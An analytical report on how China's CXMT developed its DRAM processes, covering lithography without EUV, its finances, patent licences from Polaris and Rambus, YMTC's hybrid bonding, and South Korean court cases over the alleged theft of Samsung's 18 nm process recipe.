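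The tightest lines on CXMT's G5 repeat every 23.9 nanometres, within the range of 23.4 to 24.0 that Choe measured on the leaders' 1b dies. But the size of the cell also depends on two other spacings, which CXMT has not published. CXMT claims that G5 produces at least 50% more dies per wafer than G4, which allows a rough estimate of its density. G4 stores 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre, so if the gain is close to 50%, G5 stores about 0.36. The leaders' 1b dies store 0.43 to 0.45, so G5 would fit a sixth to a fifth fewer bits into the same area, which would put it between 1a and 1b. The 50% figure also includes faulty dies, and CXMT has not disclosed its yield, as Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone* points out.

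CXMT has caught up faster in product speed. It launched LPDDR5, a low-power memory for phones, in November 2023, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Launches First Domestic LPDDR5, Collaborating with Industry Partners for Market Expansion* (2023). TrendForce's *CXMT Confirms LPDDR5X Mass Production Began in May* (2025) dates mass production of the faster LPDDR5X to May 2025. LPDDR6 followed in September 2026, in a Xiaomi folding phone. TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026) gives its top speed as 12,800 megabits per second on each line, though it runs at 10,667 in the phone. Samsung planned the same top speed but had not said when it would start mass production, and SK hynix reportedly aimed for 14,400.

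LPDDR6 and DDR5 are interface standards, and a firm can meet them with an older process if it accepts a larger die. CXMT announced LPDDR6 before G5, and the first G5 products it disclosed were LPDDR5X, so it may well make LPDDR6 on G4. The speeds show that CXMT can design good circuits and test them well. Phone makers seem to agree. *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* cites a supply chain source who told Yicai that more than 30% of the Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, use CXMT's LPDDR memory.

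### Drawing fine lines without EUV

The finest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is *k* × λ / *NA*, where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best machines that use 193-nanometre light have an *NA* of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV machines with an *NA* of 0.33 have a limit of about 10 nanometres. The half-pitches printed on production lines stay some way above these limits.

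Multiple patterning gets past the first limit by turning a film on the two sides of each printed line into two finer lines. One round halves the spacing and lowers the limit to 18 nanometres, and a second lowers it to 9. CXMT needed at least one round for the 22.5-nanometre lines of G1. The 17.0-nanometre lines of G3 were just too fine for one round, and the company confirms that it uses quadruple patterning, which takes two rounds, for G5. To get lines every 23.9 nanometres, it would start by printing lines every 95.6.

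The film has to be extremely even because its thickness sets the width of the lines and, indirectly, of the gaps between them. If lines and gaps should both be 12 nanometres wide and the second film is one nanometre too thick, some gaps shrink by two nanometres, a sixth of their width, while others don't change. The maker also needs further exposures to cut the continuous lines in exactly the right places, because the active silicon in DRAM consists of short islands, about 85 nanometres long in Samsung's 1b.

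Each round adds film deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, so each wafer takes up more machine capacity and has more chances to develop defects. CXMT doesn't publish its step counts or yields, but in a hypothetical process with 50 extra steps that each spoiled one die in a thousand, about 5% of the dies would be lost. Morningstar expects such workarounds to lower CXMT's yields and keep it less profitable than its rivals.

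Forecasts of trouble have so far been slightly too pessimistic about timing. According to DIGITIMES, TechInsights expected in early 2025 that CXMT would reach only sample production of G5 in the second half of 2026, and warned that yields could be a problem without EUV. CXMT announced mass production in September of that year. In theory, two rounds of patterning are enough for one more generation, perhaps two. Morningstar thinks progress without EUV will become increasingly difficult after the next generation.

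Lithography is also only part of the problem. As cells shrink, their capacitors have to become deeper to hold enough charge. Etching such deep, narrow holes is very difficult, and EUV doesn't help with it. G5's capacitors are about 45 times as deep as they are wide, and SK hynix has said the ratio will have to exceed 100 once DRAM's critical dimensions fall below 10 nanometres.

### The 4F² cell

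A DRAM maker can also fit more cells into the same area by arranging them more compactly. Engineers measure cell area in units of F², where F is the width of the narrowest line. The usual design is nominally 3F by 2F, or 6F². In a grid of crossing lines, the smallest possible cell has room for one line and one gap in each direction, so it measures 2F by 2F, or 4F².

In the 6F² cell, the transistor lies in the silicon, with its connections to the bit line and the capacitor side by side. A vertical transistor is a pillar with the bit line connected at the bottom, the gate wrapped around the middle and the capacitor on top, so the whole cell fits where two lines cross. Going from 6F² to 4F² is attractive to a firm without EUV because it cuts the area of each cell by a third without requiring finer lines. CXMT's move from G3 to G4 cut the area by only a fifth and required a new process.

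Wang and colleagues explain that DRAM makers have already made one such change, going from 8F² to 6F² by sinking the gate into a trench in the silicon, a design called the buried word line. The vertical transistor is a bigger step, because the maker has to put wiring under the pillars and form identical gates around billions of them. Choe's roadmap shows the leading firms adopting 4F² only after 1d, the generation that follows 1c.

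CXMT may sell DRAM with a 4F² cell before the leading memory makers do. Its president has said that its first 4F² product, a DDR5 module for servers, will arrive by the end of 2026. YMTC also plans a 4F² cell with a vertical transistor for the DRAM at its third factory. Neither product had reached an outside laboratory by early December. A first product would not show that CXMT can make the cell cheaply, but if a teardown finds the cell, it will be hard to explain as a copy of something the leaders already sell.

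### Money, people and patents

CXMT's prospectus gives its accounts from 2022 to the middle of 2025, in billions of yuan.

| Period | Revenue | Research spending | Net loss | Research staff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 2,606 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 2,891 |
| 2024 | 24.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 4,143 |
| First half of 2025 | 15.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4,653 |

CXMT spent about half of its revenue on research in 2022 and 2023 and about a quarter after that, for a total of ¥18.9 billion in three and a half years. Its factories cost far more. In 2024, depreciation alone was ¥14.9 billion, more than twice the research budget. Most of the research presumably happens on the production lines, so research and factory costs are hard to separate.

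By mid-2025 the company, founded in 2016, held 3,116 Chinese patents, including 2,348 invention patents, and 2,473 foreign patents. These totals show that its engineers produce new work, but not how good the work is or what it builds on.

According to Wang and colleagues, investment vehicles of Hefei, the city where CXMT has its headquarters, put up ¥14.4 billion of the ¥18 billion for the first phase and never fully exited, although later investors diluted their share. When CXMT applied to list, one of these vehicles was the largest shareholder, with 21.67%, and state-backed investors together held over 30%, but no shareholder had control. CXMT's accumulated deficit was ¥40.9 billion in mid-2025 and still about ¥36.7 billion after its first annual profit, in 2025. Few private investors would have waited that long, but a firm that develops a DRAM process by trial and error needs such patient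 investors.

After the shortage began, CXMT earned ¥24.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 王 (2026) in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*. That is more than all its research spending in the table. Profit for the first nine months was ¥132.0 billion, three and a half times the accumulated deficit. Higher prices explain nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's average price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters, reaching 4.3 times its starting level, while shipments grew by only 11% in the last of those quarters.

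The profits are therefore weak evidence of technical skill, but they will pay for a great deal of research. CXMT had already set aside ¥9 billion from its share sale for future DRAM technology. According to a Phoenix News report cited by TrendForce, HBM and advanced packaging are among the priorities for that money, although the prospectus has no separate project for them.

### YMTC's Xtacking

A flash memory chip consists mainly of an array of cells stacked in hundreds of layers and the control circuits that read and write them. A maker that builds both on one wafer has to compromise, because the heat needed to build the array can damage the control circuits' transistors. YMTC builds them on separate wafers, then joins the wafers face to face by hybrid bonding. It calls this method Xtacking.

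YMTC can then make each wafer with the process that suits it. According to Choe, the benefits include better control of the transistors and more freedom in what the circuits can do. The difficulties he lists are aligning the wafers, mechanical stress, hollows left by polishing, and dirt. YMTC has worked on these through four generations of Xtacking. Kioxia, the Japanese flash maker, now uses a similar method in its 218-layer chips, and Samsung took a licence to YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025.

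YMTC was early in making hybrid bonding, a technique already used in camera sensors, work for flash memory in volume. It could not have got this from a stolen Samsung process, because Samsung did not make its flash that way. YMTC's chips are also competitive. Its newest die has 267 working layers, compared with 276 on Micron's, although most of the chips it ships still have 160 or 232. Counterpoint ranked YMTC third in the world in the second quarter of 2026, with 14% of flash shipments, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

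YMTC's bonding technology, Xtacking, matters for HBM because the industry expects taller stacks to need hybrid bonding. XMC, YMTC's former foundry business, has been using the technology to develop HBM packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026). But Xtacking joins two wafers once, while an HBM stack needs a dozen or more joints between very thin dies (about 37 micrometres thick in Samsung's 12-high HBM3) and copper vias through nearly all of the dies. XMC was still working on its vias at the time of the report, and it has no DRAM of its own to stack.

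### Chinese tools for HBM

A fully Chinese HBM stack would also need Chinese machines. Naura, which has about 30% of China's market for etching equipment, reportedly offers tools to etch the holes for the vias, deposit the films that line them, and clean the wafers before bonding. Maxwell has reportedly developed a hybrid-bonding machine. U-Precision also offers HBM packaging equipment, but Tom's Hardware could not establish what the equipment does or whether anyone has bought it.

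These accounts originate with the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, and none shows that a memory maker uses the tools in mass production. Naura's market share in etching equipment generally is some reason to take its HBM tools seriously, but there have been few chances to test them in production. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM. Tom's Hardware adds that new domestic machines could slow the improvement in yields, since the maker would have to learn to make a new product on unfamiliar equipment.

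CXMT also relied on foreign help with its ordinary DRAM, at least until early 2025. TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) reported that American toolmakers had begun to withdraw their staff from CXMT's factories in mid-February, after new US rules, and predicted that its process development and yields would suffer. CXMT still put LPDDR5X into production three months later and G5 the next year. It says that it developed G5 with Chinese equipment makers. G5 shows that CXMT can do without the American toolmakers' staff, but the company presumably still used the American machines already in its factories.

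### Where the first process came from

In its prospectus, CXMT says it mastered the core technologies of DRAM mainly through its own research, and its table of those technologies lists independent research as the source of every one, including its first process. According to Wang and colleagues, however, CXMT's leaders once said publicly that they had obtained about 2.8 terabytes of technical documents from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Wang and colleagues also trace the buried word line design in CXMT's first process to a Qimonda cell of the 46 nm class.

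Both accounts could be accurate if "independent" means only that CXMT's own staff turned the documents into a working process. That would have taken real work, since a cell designed for 46 nanometres can't simply be scaled down to 22.5. But the word would then not indicate where the design began. The prospectus also describes five senior technical staff without crediting any of them with developing the first process itself. It credits one, Cao Kanyu, with leading the development of the third and fourth processes, and others with the first generation's chip design and its move into mass production.

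The timing also makes it unlikely that CXMT developed its technology entirely on its own. It had a DDR4 product three years after it was founded, and its founder's previous company designed flash memory and had no factory. Money can speed up building a factory much more than it can speed up the thousands of experiments behind a DRAM process.

CXMT's later processes are better evidence of its own ability, though not equally good. G3 is in the same 18 nm class as the Samsung process whose recipe is at issue in South Korea's cases over CXMT, so making it does not prove that CXMT developed it itself. G4 and G5 have finer lines than either the Qimonda cell or the Samsung process. To make them, CXMT's engineers had to find new settings for the patterning, etching and capacitors and get them to work in volume production. Morningstar estimates that in doing so the firm cut its lag from between six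 and nine years to three or four. The engineers might have taken much longer without someone else's design to start from.

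## What did patents and licences give them?

CXMT's starting design came from Qimonda, the bankrupt German firm that had been Infineon's memory business and Europe's leading DRAM maker. By 2016 Samsung, SK hynix and Micron dominated DRAM and had built up four decades of patents. Wang and colleagues point out that Qimonda's patents and cell design came from outside that group, so a newcomer could acquire them without asking a competitor.

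### The Qimonda patents

In June 2015 Infineon sold roughly 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for about €30 million to Polaris Innovations, a subsidiary of the Canadian patent-licensing firm WiLAN. That is about €4,300 each, less than it usually costs to get a patent granted. Polaris presumably expected to earn money from a small share of them.

Quarterhill's *WiLAN Subsidiary and CXMT Enter into License and Acquisition Agreements* (2019) describes two agreements that CXMT signed with Polaris in December 2019. CXMT took a licence to "numerous" DRAM patents from the Infineon purchase under one agreement and bought a number of DRAM patents under the other. The companies kept the price and all other terms confidential.

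A licence only protects CXMT from being sued by Polaris. If CXMT owns a patent, it can also sue other firms over it or trade them a licence for one to their patents. This helps a small company whose three main competitors hold far more patents. Some of the 2,473 foreign patents CXMT held in mid-2025 may be Qimonda inventions, so the total can't be treated as a count of what its own engineers invented.

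The licence gave CXMT legal security. In the announcement, its chairman, Zhu Yiming, described the agreements as a way to "secure rights to operate its DRAM business". The licence cannot be how CXMT learned to make DRAM, because its first factory was already in production when it signed.

Those rights are also losing value. Nearly all of Qimonda's patents will have expired by about 2029, twenty years after it went bankrupt, and anyone will then be able to use the inventions. CXMT writes off patents over five years, so the ones it bought from Polaris would have had no book value left by about the end of 2024.

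### What the buried word line contributed

In a DRAM cell, a transistor connects the capacitor to the bit line, the wire that carries the stored charge to a sensing circuit. Qimonda's design buries the word line, which switches the transistor on, in a trench in the silicon.

Wang and colleagues describe two benefits besides the smaller cell. The current has to travel around the trench, which lengthens its path without using more surface area, so less charge leaks away. The word line also sits further from the bit line, which reduces the stray capacitance between them.

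The bit line's lower capacitance makes each bit easier to read. When the transistor opens, charge flows between the capacitor and the bit line, and the bit line's voltage changes by (*V*/2) × *C*s / (*C*s + *C*b), where *V* is the supply voltage, *C*s the capacitance of the cell and *C*b that of the bit line. With a supply of 1.1 volts and the 7.4 femtofarads of Samsung's 18 nm cell, the change is 86 millivolts for a hypothetical bit line of 40 femtofarads. Reducing the bit line to 30 femtofarads raises the change to 109 millivolts, which gives the sensing circuit about a quarter more signal.

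Qimonda was also the last major firm to build its capacitors as deep holes in the silicon, while its competitors stacked theirs above the transistors. Before it failed, it had been developing a cell with a stacked capacitor and a buried word line, a combination all three leading firms now use. CXMT therefore started with the type of cell the industry had settled on, which probably saved it from spending years on a dead end.

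Qimonda's cell was still much larger than a modern one. It belonged to the 46 nm class, and a 6F² cell with 46 nm lines has a nominal area of about 0.0127 square micrometres. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes cells in CXMT's first DDR4 chip that are a little over a third of that size. Samsung's 18 nm cells are about a fifth of the size of Qimonda's.

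Much of what CXMT needed to get there would have been new to Qimonda. A single exposure can print lines with a half-pitch of 46 nanometres, but even CXMT's first process needed multiple patterning. A capacitor that holds a similar charge on a fifth of the area also has to be much taller for its width. Wang and colleagues write that Qimonda's cell had worked only in the laboratory, so the company's engineers had no experience of making it at a good yield. CXMT got a good idea of what to build from the design, but it would have learned far more about how to build it from a working recipe for an 18 nm process, such as the Samsung document in the Korean court cases.

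### Did CXMT also get Qimonda's documents?

CXMT's leaders claimed that the company obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. If so, the documents matter more than the patents, because they could contain know-how that Qimonda never published. The evidence for the claim is thin, because Wang and colleagues don't say when CXMT's leaders made it or who supplied the files.

The joint announcement with Polaris mentions only patents. Polaris might have passed on documents under the confidential terms, but they could also have come from Qimonda's bankruptcy administrators, its former employees, or its research centre in Xi'an, which employed 400 to 500 engineers and which the Chinese state-backed group Tsinghua Unigroup later bought. The transfer was an ordinary purchase of know-how if the owner of the documents sold them, but not if employees took them without permission.

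The size of the collection suggests that it held more than patents. At two megabytes each, all 7,000 patents and applications would take up 14 gigabytes, but the collection was 2.8 terabytes, 200 times as much. The rest could be process records, which would be very useful, or chip layouts and microscope images, which take up a lot of space and may be worth much less. CXMT's leaders also had a reason to play up the German documents, since a lawful origin for the company's technology would help to answer suspicions that it came from Samsung or Micron.

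CXMT had people who could have understood such files. It hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters as a technical consultant after his 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda, where he ran the early development of stacked capacitors. According to Wang and colleagues, he could tell CXMT's engineers which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to move the cell into volume production. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) also reports that CXMT recruited from Qimonda and Infineon. The article is otherwise harsh on the company, but it distinguishes ordinary hiring and patent purchases from the theft of trade secrets.

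It is therefore plausible, but not established, that CXMT had the documents. Kuesters's role is better documented, and an experienced engineer who knew why Qimonda had made its choices may well have been more useful than the documents.

### The Rambus licence

In April 2020 CXMT took a second licence from Rambus, an American company that develops memory interfaces and licenses its patents. CDRinfo's *ChangXin Memory Technologies Signed Patent License Agreement With Rambus* reports that the licence covers a wide range of DRAM patents. Rambus's chief executive, Luc Seraphin, called it a long-term agreement. CnTechPost adds that the two companies agreed not to disclose anything else about it.

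CXMT was already making DDR4 and LPDDR4X by then, so this licence too covered products it could already make. The announcement doesn't mention technical help. HBM is a kind of DRAM, and some of the patents may apply to it, but nobody outside the two companies can tell without seeing the terms.

Neither Polaris nor Rambus could protect CXMT against claims from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. CXMT warns investors in its prospectus that it may face disputes or lawsuits with competitors over technology and intellectual property. Companies routinely include such warnings, so this one is not evidence that anyone is preparing a case. A patent applies only in the country that granted it, so a firm that sells most of its memory in China can tolerate this risk more easily than one that depends on exports.

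### Hybrid-bonding patents in both directions

In October 2021, the American company Xperi announced that YMTC had licensed its hybrid-bonding patents for flash memory (Xperi, 2021). YMTC was already selling flash made with Xtacking, so this was again permission for something the licensee could already do. The licence may have spared YMTC a lawsuit like the one over hybrid bonding that Adeia, which grew out of Xperi's licensing business, later brought against AMD.

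YMTC and two foreign memory makers, SK hynix and Micron, all licensed patents from the American firm Xperi, but only SK hynix is known to have received technology as well. According to TechPowerUp, its agreement included the transfer of DBI Ultra, a way to bond individual dies. An HBM maker needs this if it wants to test its dies and stack only the good ones. Xperi's announcement about YMTC mentions no such transfer, and Xperi (2022) describes Micron's licence as access to its patents on hybrid bonding.

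Technology transfer did not give SK hynix a finished product, and long afterwards the company was still reporting test results for its 12-die hybrid-bonded stack. A Chinese firm that managed to buy the same technology package would probably also need years to start production.

By February 2025 YMTC was reportedly licensing its own patents to Samsung. Samsung had built its flash with the control circuits underneath the cells, on the same wafer. TrendForce, citing ZDNet, explains that beyond 400 layers the manufacturing process strains those circuits and makes them less reliable, so Samsung wanted to build them on a separate wafer and bond the two together. It reports that Xperi, YMTC and Taiwan's TSMC held most of the relevant patents, and that Samsung would have found it hard to design around YMTC's in its next three generations of flash. TechRadar's *Well, that's unexpected* relays a similar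 account from ChosunBiz, which thought Samsung had probably signed to avoid a patent dispute. Both are press accounts, and neither gives the terms of the licence.

This reported licence is good evidence that YMTC owns inventions its competitors need, because a firm as large as Samsung would be unlikely to pay for patents it could easily challenge or avoid. It doesn't show that YMTC taught Samsung how to bond wafers, just as YMTC's licence from Xperi doesn't show that Xperi taught YMTC.

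The same patents could become important for HBM. TrendForce's *China's YMTC Dominates Hybrid Bonding Patents* (2025) reports that Samsung and SK hynix have each disclosed fewer hybrid-bonding patents than YMTC, at a time when memory makers are considering the method for HBM as well as flash. If they adopt it, they may need a licence from YMTC if its patents cover stacking separate dies and not only joining whole wafers. CXMT could also ask YMTC for a licence and would probably get one more easily than Samsung or SK hynix, but it would still have to develop the bonding process.

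### The attempt to buy Micron

A firm that buys a whole memory maker gets things a patent licence doesn't include, such as the factories, the process records and, if they stay, the engineers. Tsinghua Unigroup tried this in 2015, when it informally offered $23 billion for Micron. That was roughly 700 times what Polaris paid for Qimonda's patents that summer, although most of the difference reflects Micron's factories and sales.

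Micron turned down Unigroup's offer. It told Unigroup that the US authorities would block the deal on national security grounds, according to unnamed people cited in the South China Morning Post's *Micron believes deal with China’s Tsinghua not possible*. Micron was referring to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an inter-agency group that can stop such mergers. Senator John McCain had already raised security concerns, according to Lincoln Daily News, which dates the rejection to July 2015, but Fortune (2015) dates the offer to August.

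Unigroup had spent more than $9.4 billion on acquisitions and investments in the previous two years, and its chairman travelled to the United States after the rejection to try to revive the deal. But Micron was the last large American maker of DRAM, and a higher price would not have removed the security objection. By contrast, a Chinese firm could buy a bankrupt German company's patents fairly easily because nobody's current production depended on them.

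### Has anyone licensed HBM itself?

The agreements described here include no licence from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron to a Chinese firm for an HBM design or a stacking process. The known licences to Chinese memory makers covered DRAM patents and the bonding of flash memory. They came from Polaris, Rambus and Xperi, none of which makes memory chips.

A confidential HBM licence remains possible but doubtful. The licensor would be helping a new competitor enter a market that three firms almost entirely control, and its government would very likely object. CXMT's reported yield of 20% to 30% also looks more like that of a firm working out the process itself, although a licensee might struggle at first too. Wang and colleagues credit CXMT's move into HBM to its engineers, including Chinese nationals who had worked abroad and some foreign experts, rather than to what it inherited from Qimonda.

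If someone announces an HBM licence for a Chinese memory maker, it will matter most whether the licence includes process settings and visits from engineers or only patents.

Many processor designers buy ready-made designs for the circuits their chips need to use an HBM stack. These purchases are easy to confuse with licences to make the memory, but they cover only circuits in the processor. The controller schedules reads, writes and refreshes, and the physical interface sends and receives the electrical signals. Rambus, for example, sells an HBM3 controller.

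A Chinese designer that buys such a controller can connect its processor to any stack that follows the standard, whether Samsung or CXMT made it. A memory maker can also buy interface circuits for the base die at the bottom of its stack, which would save it some design work. But neither purchase would help a memory maker drill the vias, thin the wafers or bond the dies.

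## What did CXMT get from Samsung?

South Korean courts have convicted two former Samsung employees of leaking the company's 18 nm DRAM technology to CXMT. The central document is a process recipe, which lists the manufacturing steps in order, with their settings and equipment. CXMT's patent licences did not include this kind of know-how. The courts have found that people at CXMT used Samsung's technology. It is less certain that CXMT's management planned the theft from the start, and much of the evidence for this comes from one of the two convicted men.

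### Recruitment in 2016

Samsung was the first company to mass-produce 10-nanometre-class DRAM. It began in February 2016, after five years of research that cost 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion), according to *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025). CXMT started up in Hefei a few months later and immediately looked for people who knew the process.

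Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT* gives the fullest account of the hiring. An interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer approached a man surnamed Jeon (South Korean media give only the defendants' surnames). Jeon had left Samsung in 2015 after 28 years of estimating the cost of equipment for its chip plants. The memory business was doing badly at the time, and many engineers were leaving. CXMT offered them at least twice their previous pay after tax, and reportedly guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won ($2.2 million).

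CXMT also hired Kim, a former department head at Samsung, to lead its development. Prosecutors say Kim then sought out the engineers CXMT needed for the 18 nm process. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?* describes how the group allegedly hid its activities. CXMT set up shell companies and moved staff between offices, and some of the Korean engineers officially worked for a fertiliser company. Executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain", and anyone facing arrest or a travel ban was to warn the others with four heart emoji.

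The secrecy is only moderate evidence of a plan to steal documents. A firm that just wanted to hire a competitor's engineers might also hide its recruiting, because the competitor or its government could try to stop the engineers from leaving.

Prosecutors say CXMT also had a written plan, called Project Hefei, which its head of development drew up in about August 2016. The plan was for CXMT to get Samsung's Process Recipe Plan by September and the key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017, and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM tech* summarises the court documents, which the South Korean outlet NoCut News obtained.

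If the document contains the timetable that prosecutors describe, CXMT intended to take the recipe before it hired the man who is said to have brought it. A Russian account of the same documents, *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев после основания* (2026), adds that no court had ruled on these claims by early September 2026. In October the Seoul High Court took into account that Jeon had compiled equipment information for the "so-called Hefei Project". That suggests the project existed but leaves open whether its plan included theft.

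### The twelve handwritten pages

CXMT first tried to write an 18 nm recipe from what its new engineers remembered. Tom's Hardware describes this as an attempt to make wafers, but CXMT was a few months old and had no factory, so the work was probably done on paper. Jeon told the court that this first recipe was far from complete.

A process architecture engineer surnamed Park then joined from Samsung, where he had worked on the 18 nm process. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Park copied the process specifications by hand onto 12 pages of notes in September 2016 and smuggled them out. After he arrived, CXMT's recipe came together quickly and grew to 615 steps, and the order of the steps hardly changed again. Park has since disappeared, probably in China, and Interpol has issued a Red Notice asking police worldwide to locate and arrest him.

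Jeon almost certainly did not do the copying, although several reports, including the Tom's Hardware article on Project Hefei, say he did. He worked on equipment budgets and left Samsung in 2015, a year before the copying. In their announcement, prosecutors attributed the copying to a researcher under an Interpol notice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*. That description fits Park.

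Copying by hand avoids the systems that flag file downloads or phones pointed at screens, but it limits how much a person can take. If 12 pages covered about 615 steps, each page held about 51, with room for little more than each step's name, the machine and a few numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* lists gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and photoresist settings among the alleged contents. Park could have written down the most important settings for each step, but hardly every setting on every machine.

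CXMT may have had more than Park's notes. Investigators searching a server found a PowerPoint file titled "reference photos" with photographs of Samsung's 18 nm recipe. After Kim's arrest, Park reportedly complained to Jeon that the paper printouts seemed to be the problem and that he had told the others not to take photos. The published accounts do not specify whether the printouts were typed copies of Park's notes or pages of Samsung's own document.

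Investigators found the file by accident while investigating Kim over another company's equipment designs. Korea JoongAng Daily dates the discovery to 2022, but The Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'* reports that South Korea's intelligence service asked prosecutors in May 2023 to investigate. The later date is more likely because part of the conduct in the equipment case took place between April and June 2023.

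Prosecutors say CXMT also obtained SK hynix process information through a supplier that employed former SK hynix staff. CXMT allegedly offered the supplier large equipment orders in exchange. If CXMT had this information, its engineers could compare how the two firms handled the same step, which would help them tell which of Samsung's settings were essential.

### Who did what, and what the courts decided

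The cases follow two phases of development at CXMT. Kim led the first phase and Yang, a former Samsung executive, led the second. Jeon handled equipment purchases.

| Defendant | Role at CXMT | Main charge | Response to the charge | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Head of first-phase development | Leaking 18 nm DRAM process information, and a supplier's equipment designs | Denied ordering or conspiring in the use of the technology | Six years and four months, final |
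| Jeon | Equipment investment | Leaking and using national core technology abroad | Denied it at trial, admitted it on appeal | Seven years, cut to five on 22 October 2026 |
| Yang | Head of second-phase development | Leaking national core technology abroad | No individual plea reported | On trial |
| Process team leaders | Eight key processes | Leaking national core technology abroad | Most deny knowing that the recipe was stolen | On trial |
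| Park | Process architecture | Allegedly copied the recipe | None, since he is missing | Wanted, not tried |

Chen and Hsiao's *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* dates Kim's indictment to January 2024 and Jeon's to May 2025. Prosecutors indicted Yang and two colleagues, surnamed Shin and Kwon, in October 2025. On 23 December 2025 prosecutors announced ten indictments, five of them against people in detention. Korea JoongAng Daily counts Jeon and Yang among the ten, so the announcement must have included people already charged. The newspaper describes the group as connected to Samsung, SK hynix or their suppliers, though some outlets presented all ten as new defendants from Samsung.

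The trial court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won in February 2025. In July an appeal court reduced the prison term to six years, partly because he had cooperated with prosecutors. It also found that he "was not involved in leaking Samsung Electronics' core business", as translated in Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025). This may mean that someone else took the recipe out of Samsung. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial because it considered passing on a secret and using it to be separate offences. Prosecutors asked for 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*, but the retrial in April 2026 added only four months to the six-year term. The Supreme Court later dismissed Kim's second appeal, according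 to Segye Ilbo's *‘반도체 기술 중국 유출’ 전 삼성전자 부장 재상고 기각*.

Accounts of what Kim did can differ widely because his case covered two sets of secrets. One was Samsung's 18 nm process, including data on seven important processes. The other was a supplier's designs for machines that perform atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. Segye Ilbo concentrates on these machines because the dispute over separate offences concerned them. It reports that Kim saw that no Chinese company had managed to make such a machine, founded a firm in China to do so, and hired three people from an equipment maker. Two of his co-defendants, Bang and another man named Kim, had worked for the supplier. They received prison terms of two and a half years and one and a half years, plus short additional sentences at the retrial.

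The equipment designs probably went to Kim's own firm, as Segye Ilbo reports. The Asia Business Daily reports that Bang and Kim gave them to CXMT itself, but its account is less detailed. Kim's firm could still have become useful to CXMT, because DRAM capacitors need insulating films whose thickness varies by no more than a few atoms, and a Chinese machine that could make them would reduce China's dependence on foreign toolmakers.

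In Jeon's narrower case, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to seven years in prison on 22 April 2026, a day before Kim's retrial ruling. It found that he had conspired with others and known he was using leaked Samsung technology. The court based this on statements by people involved, the content of the technical material, and his work at the time, according to 박 in *'반도체 핵심기술 유출' 前 삼성전자 직원, 1심 징역 7년*. The court also doubted whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour.

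Jeon received about 2.9 billion won from CXMT over six years, including incentives and stock options, an average of about 480 million won a year. This looks more like his total pay than a payment for the information, which is how Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* describes it.

The remaining defendants say that former Samsung engineers worked out the process by pooling their experience and memories, and that they did not know anyone had stolen the recipe. One of their lawyers says the Korean employees often drank together and messaged each other about trivial things, but never mentioned a theft.

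If experienced engineers could reconstruct the process from general skill, some of their work would be lawful. But CXMT seems to have tried this first and failed. Prosecutors also say that the later recipe contained notation and comments peculiar to Samsung, which former Samsung engineers would have recognised. The notation alone would not prove much, because engineers might write in a former employer's style out of habit. Copied comments about how Samsung had developed a particular step would be far harder to explain. The judges will still have to decide what each defendant saw and understood.

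### Did CXMT's management order the theft?

The most direct evidence comes from Jeon, who testified in a related trial in August 2026 that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had planned from the beginning to base their DRAM on Samsung's recipe. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, which relays a Maeil Business report, he said the company had no research facilities when it was founded and did not intend to develop the technology itself.

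Jeon also gave the court a written statement about David Wang, then CXMT's chief executive. He wrote that Wang summoned him and other Korean employees between October and December 2016 and told them, "Bring me all the Samsung process recipes and equipment information you have". Wang allegedly threatened to report them to the South Korean government if they refused, and said he had contacts who could check whether the information came from Samsung.

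Jeon stood to benefit from this account, which presents him as a frightened employee under pressure from his superiors. He had denied the charges throughout his first trial and changed his position only after receiving a seven-year sentence. The High Court then reduced his sentence by two years, partly because his testimony in the other case had helped establish the facts and partly because he had not been directly involved in developing chips. The reduction does not mean that the court accepted everything he said about Wang.

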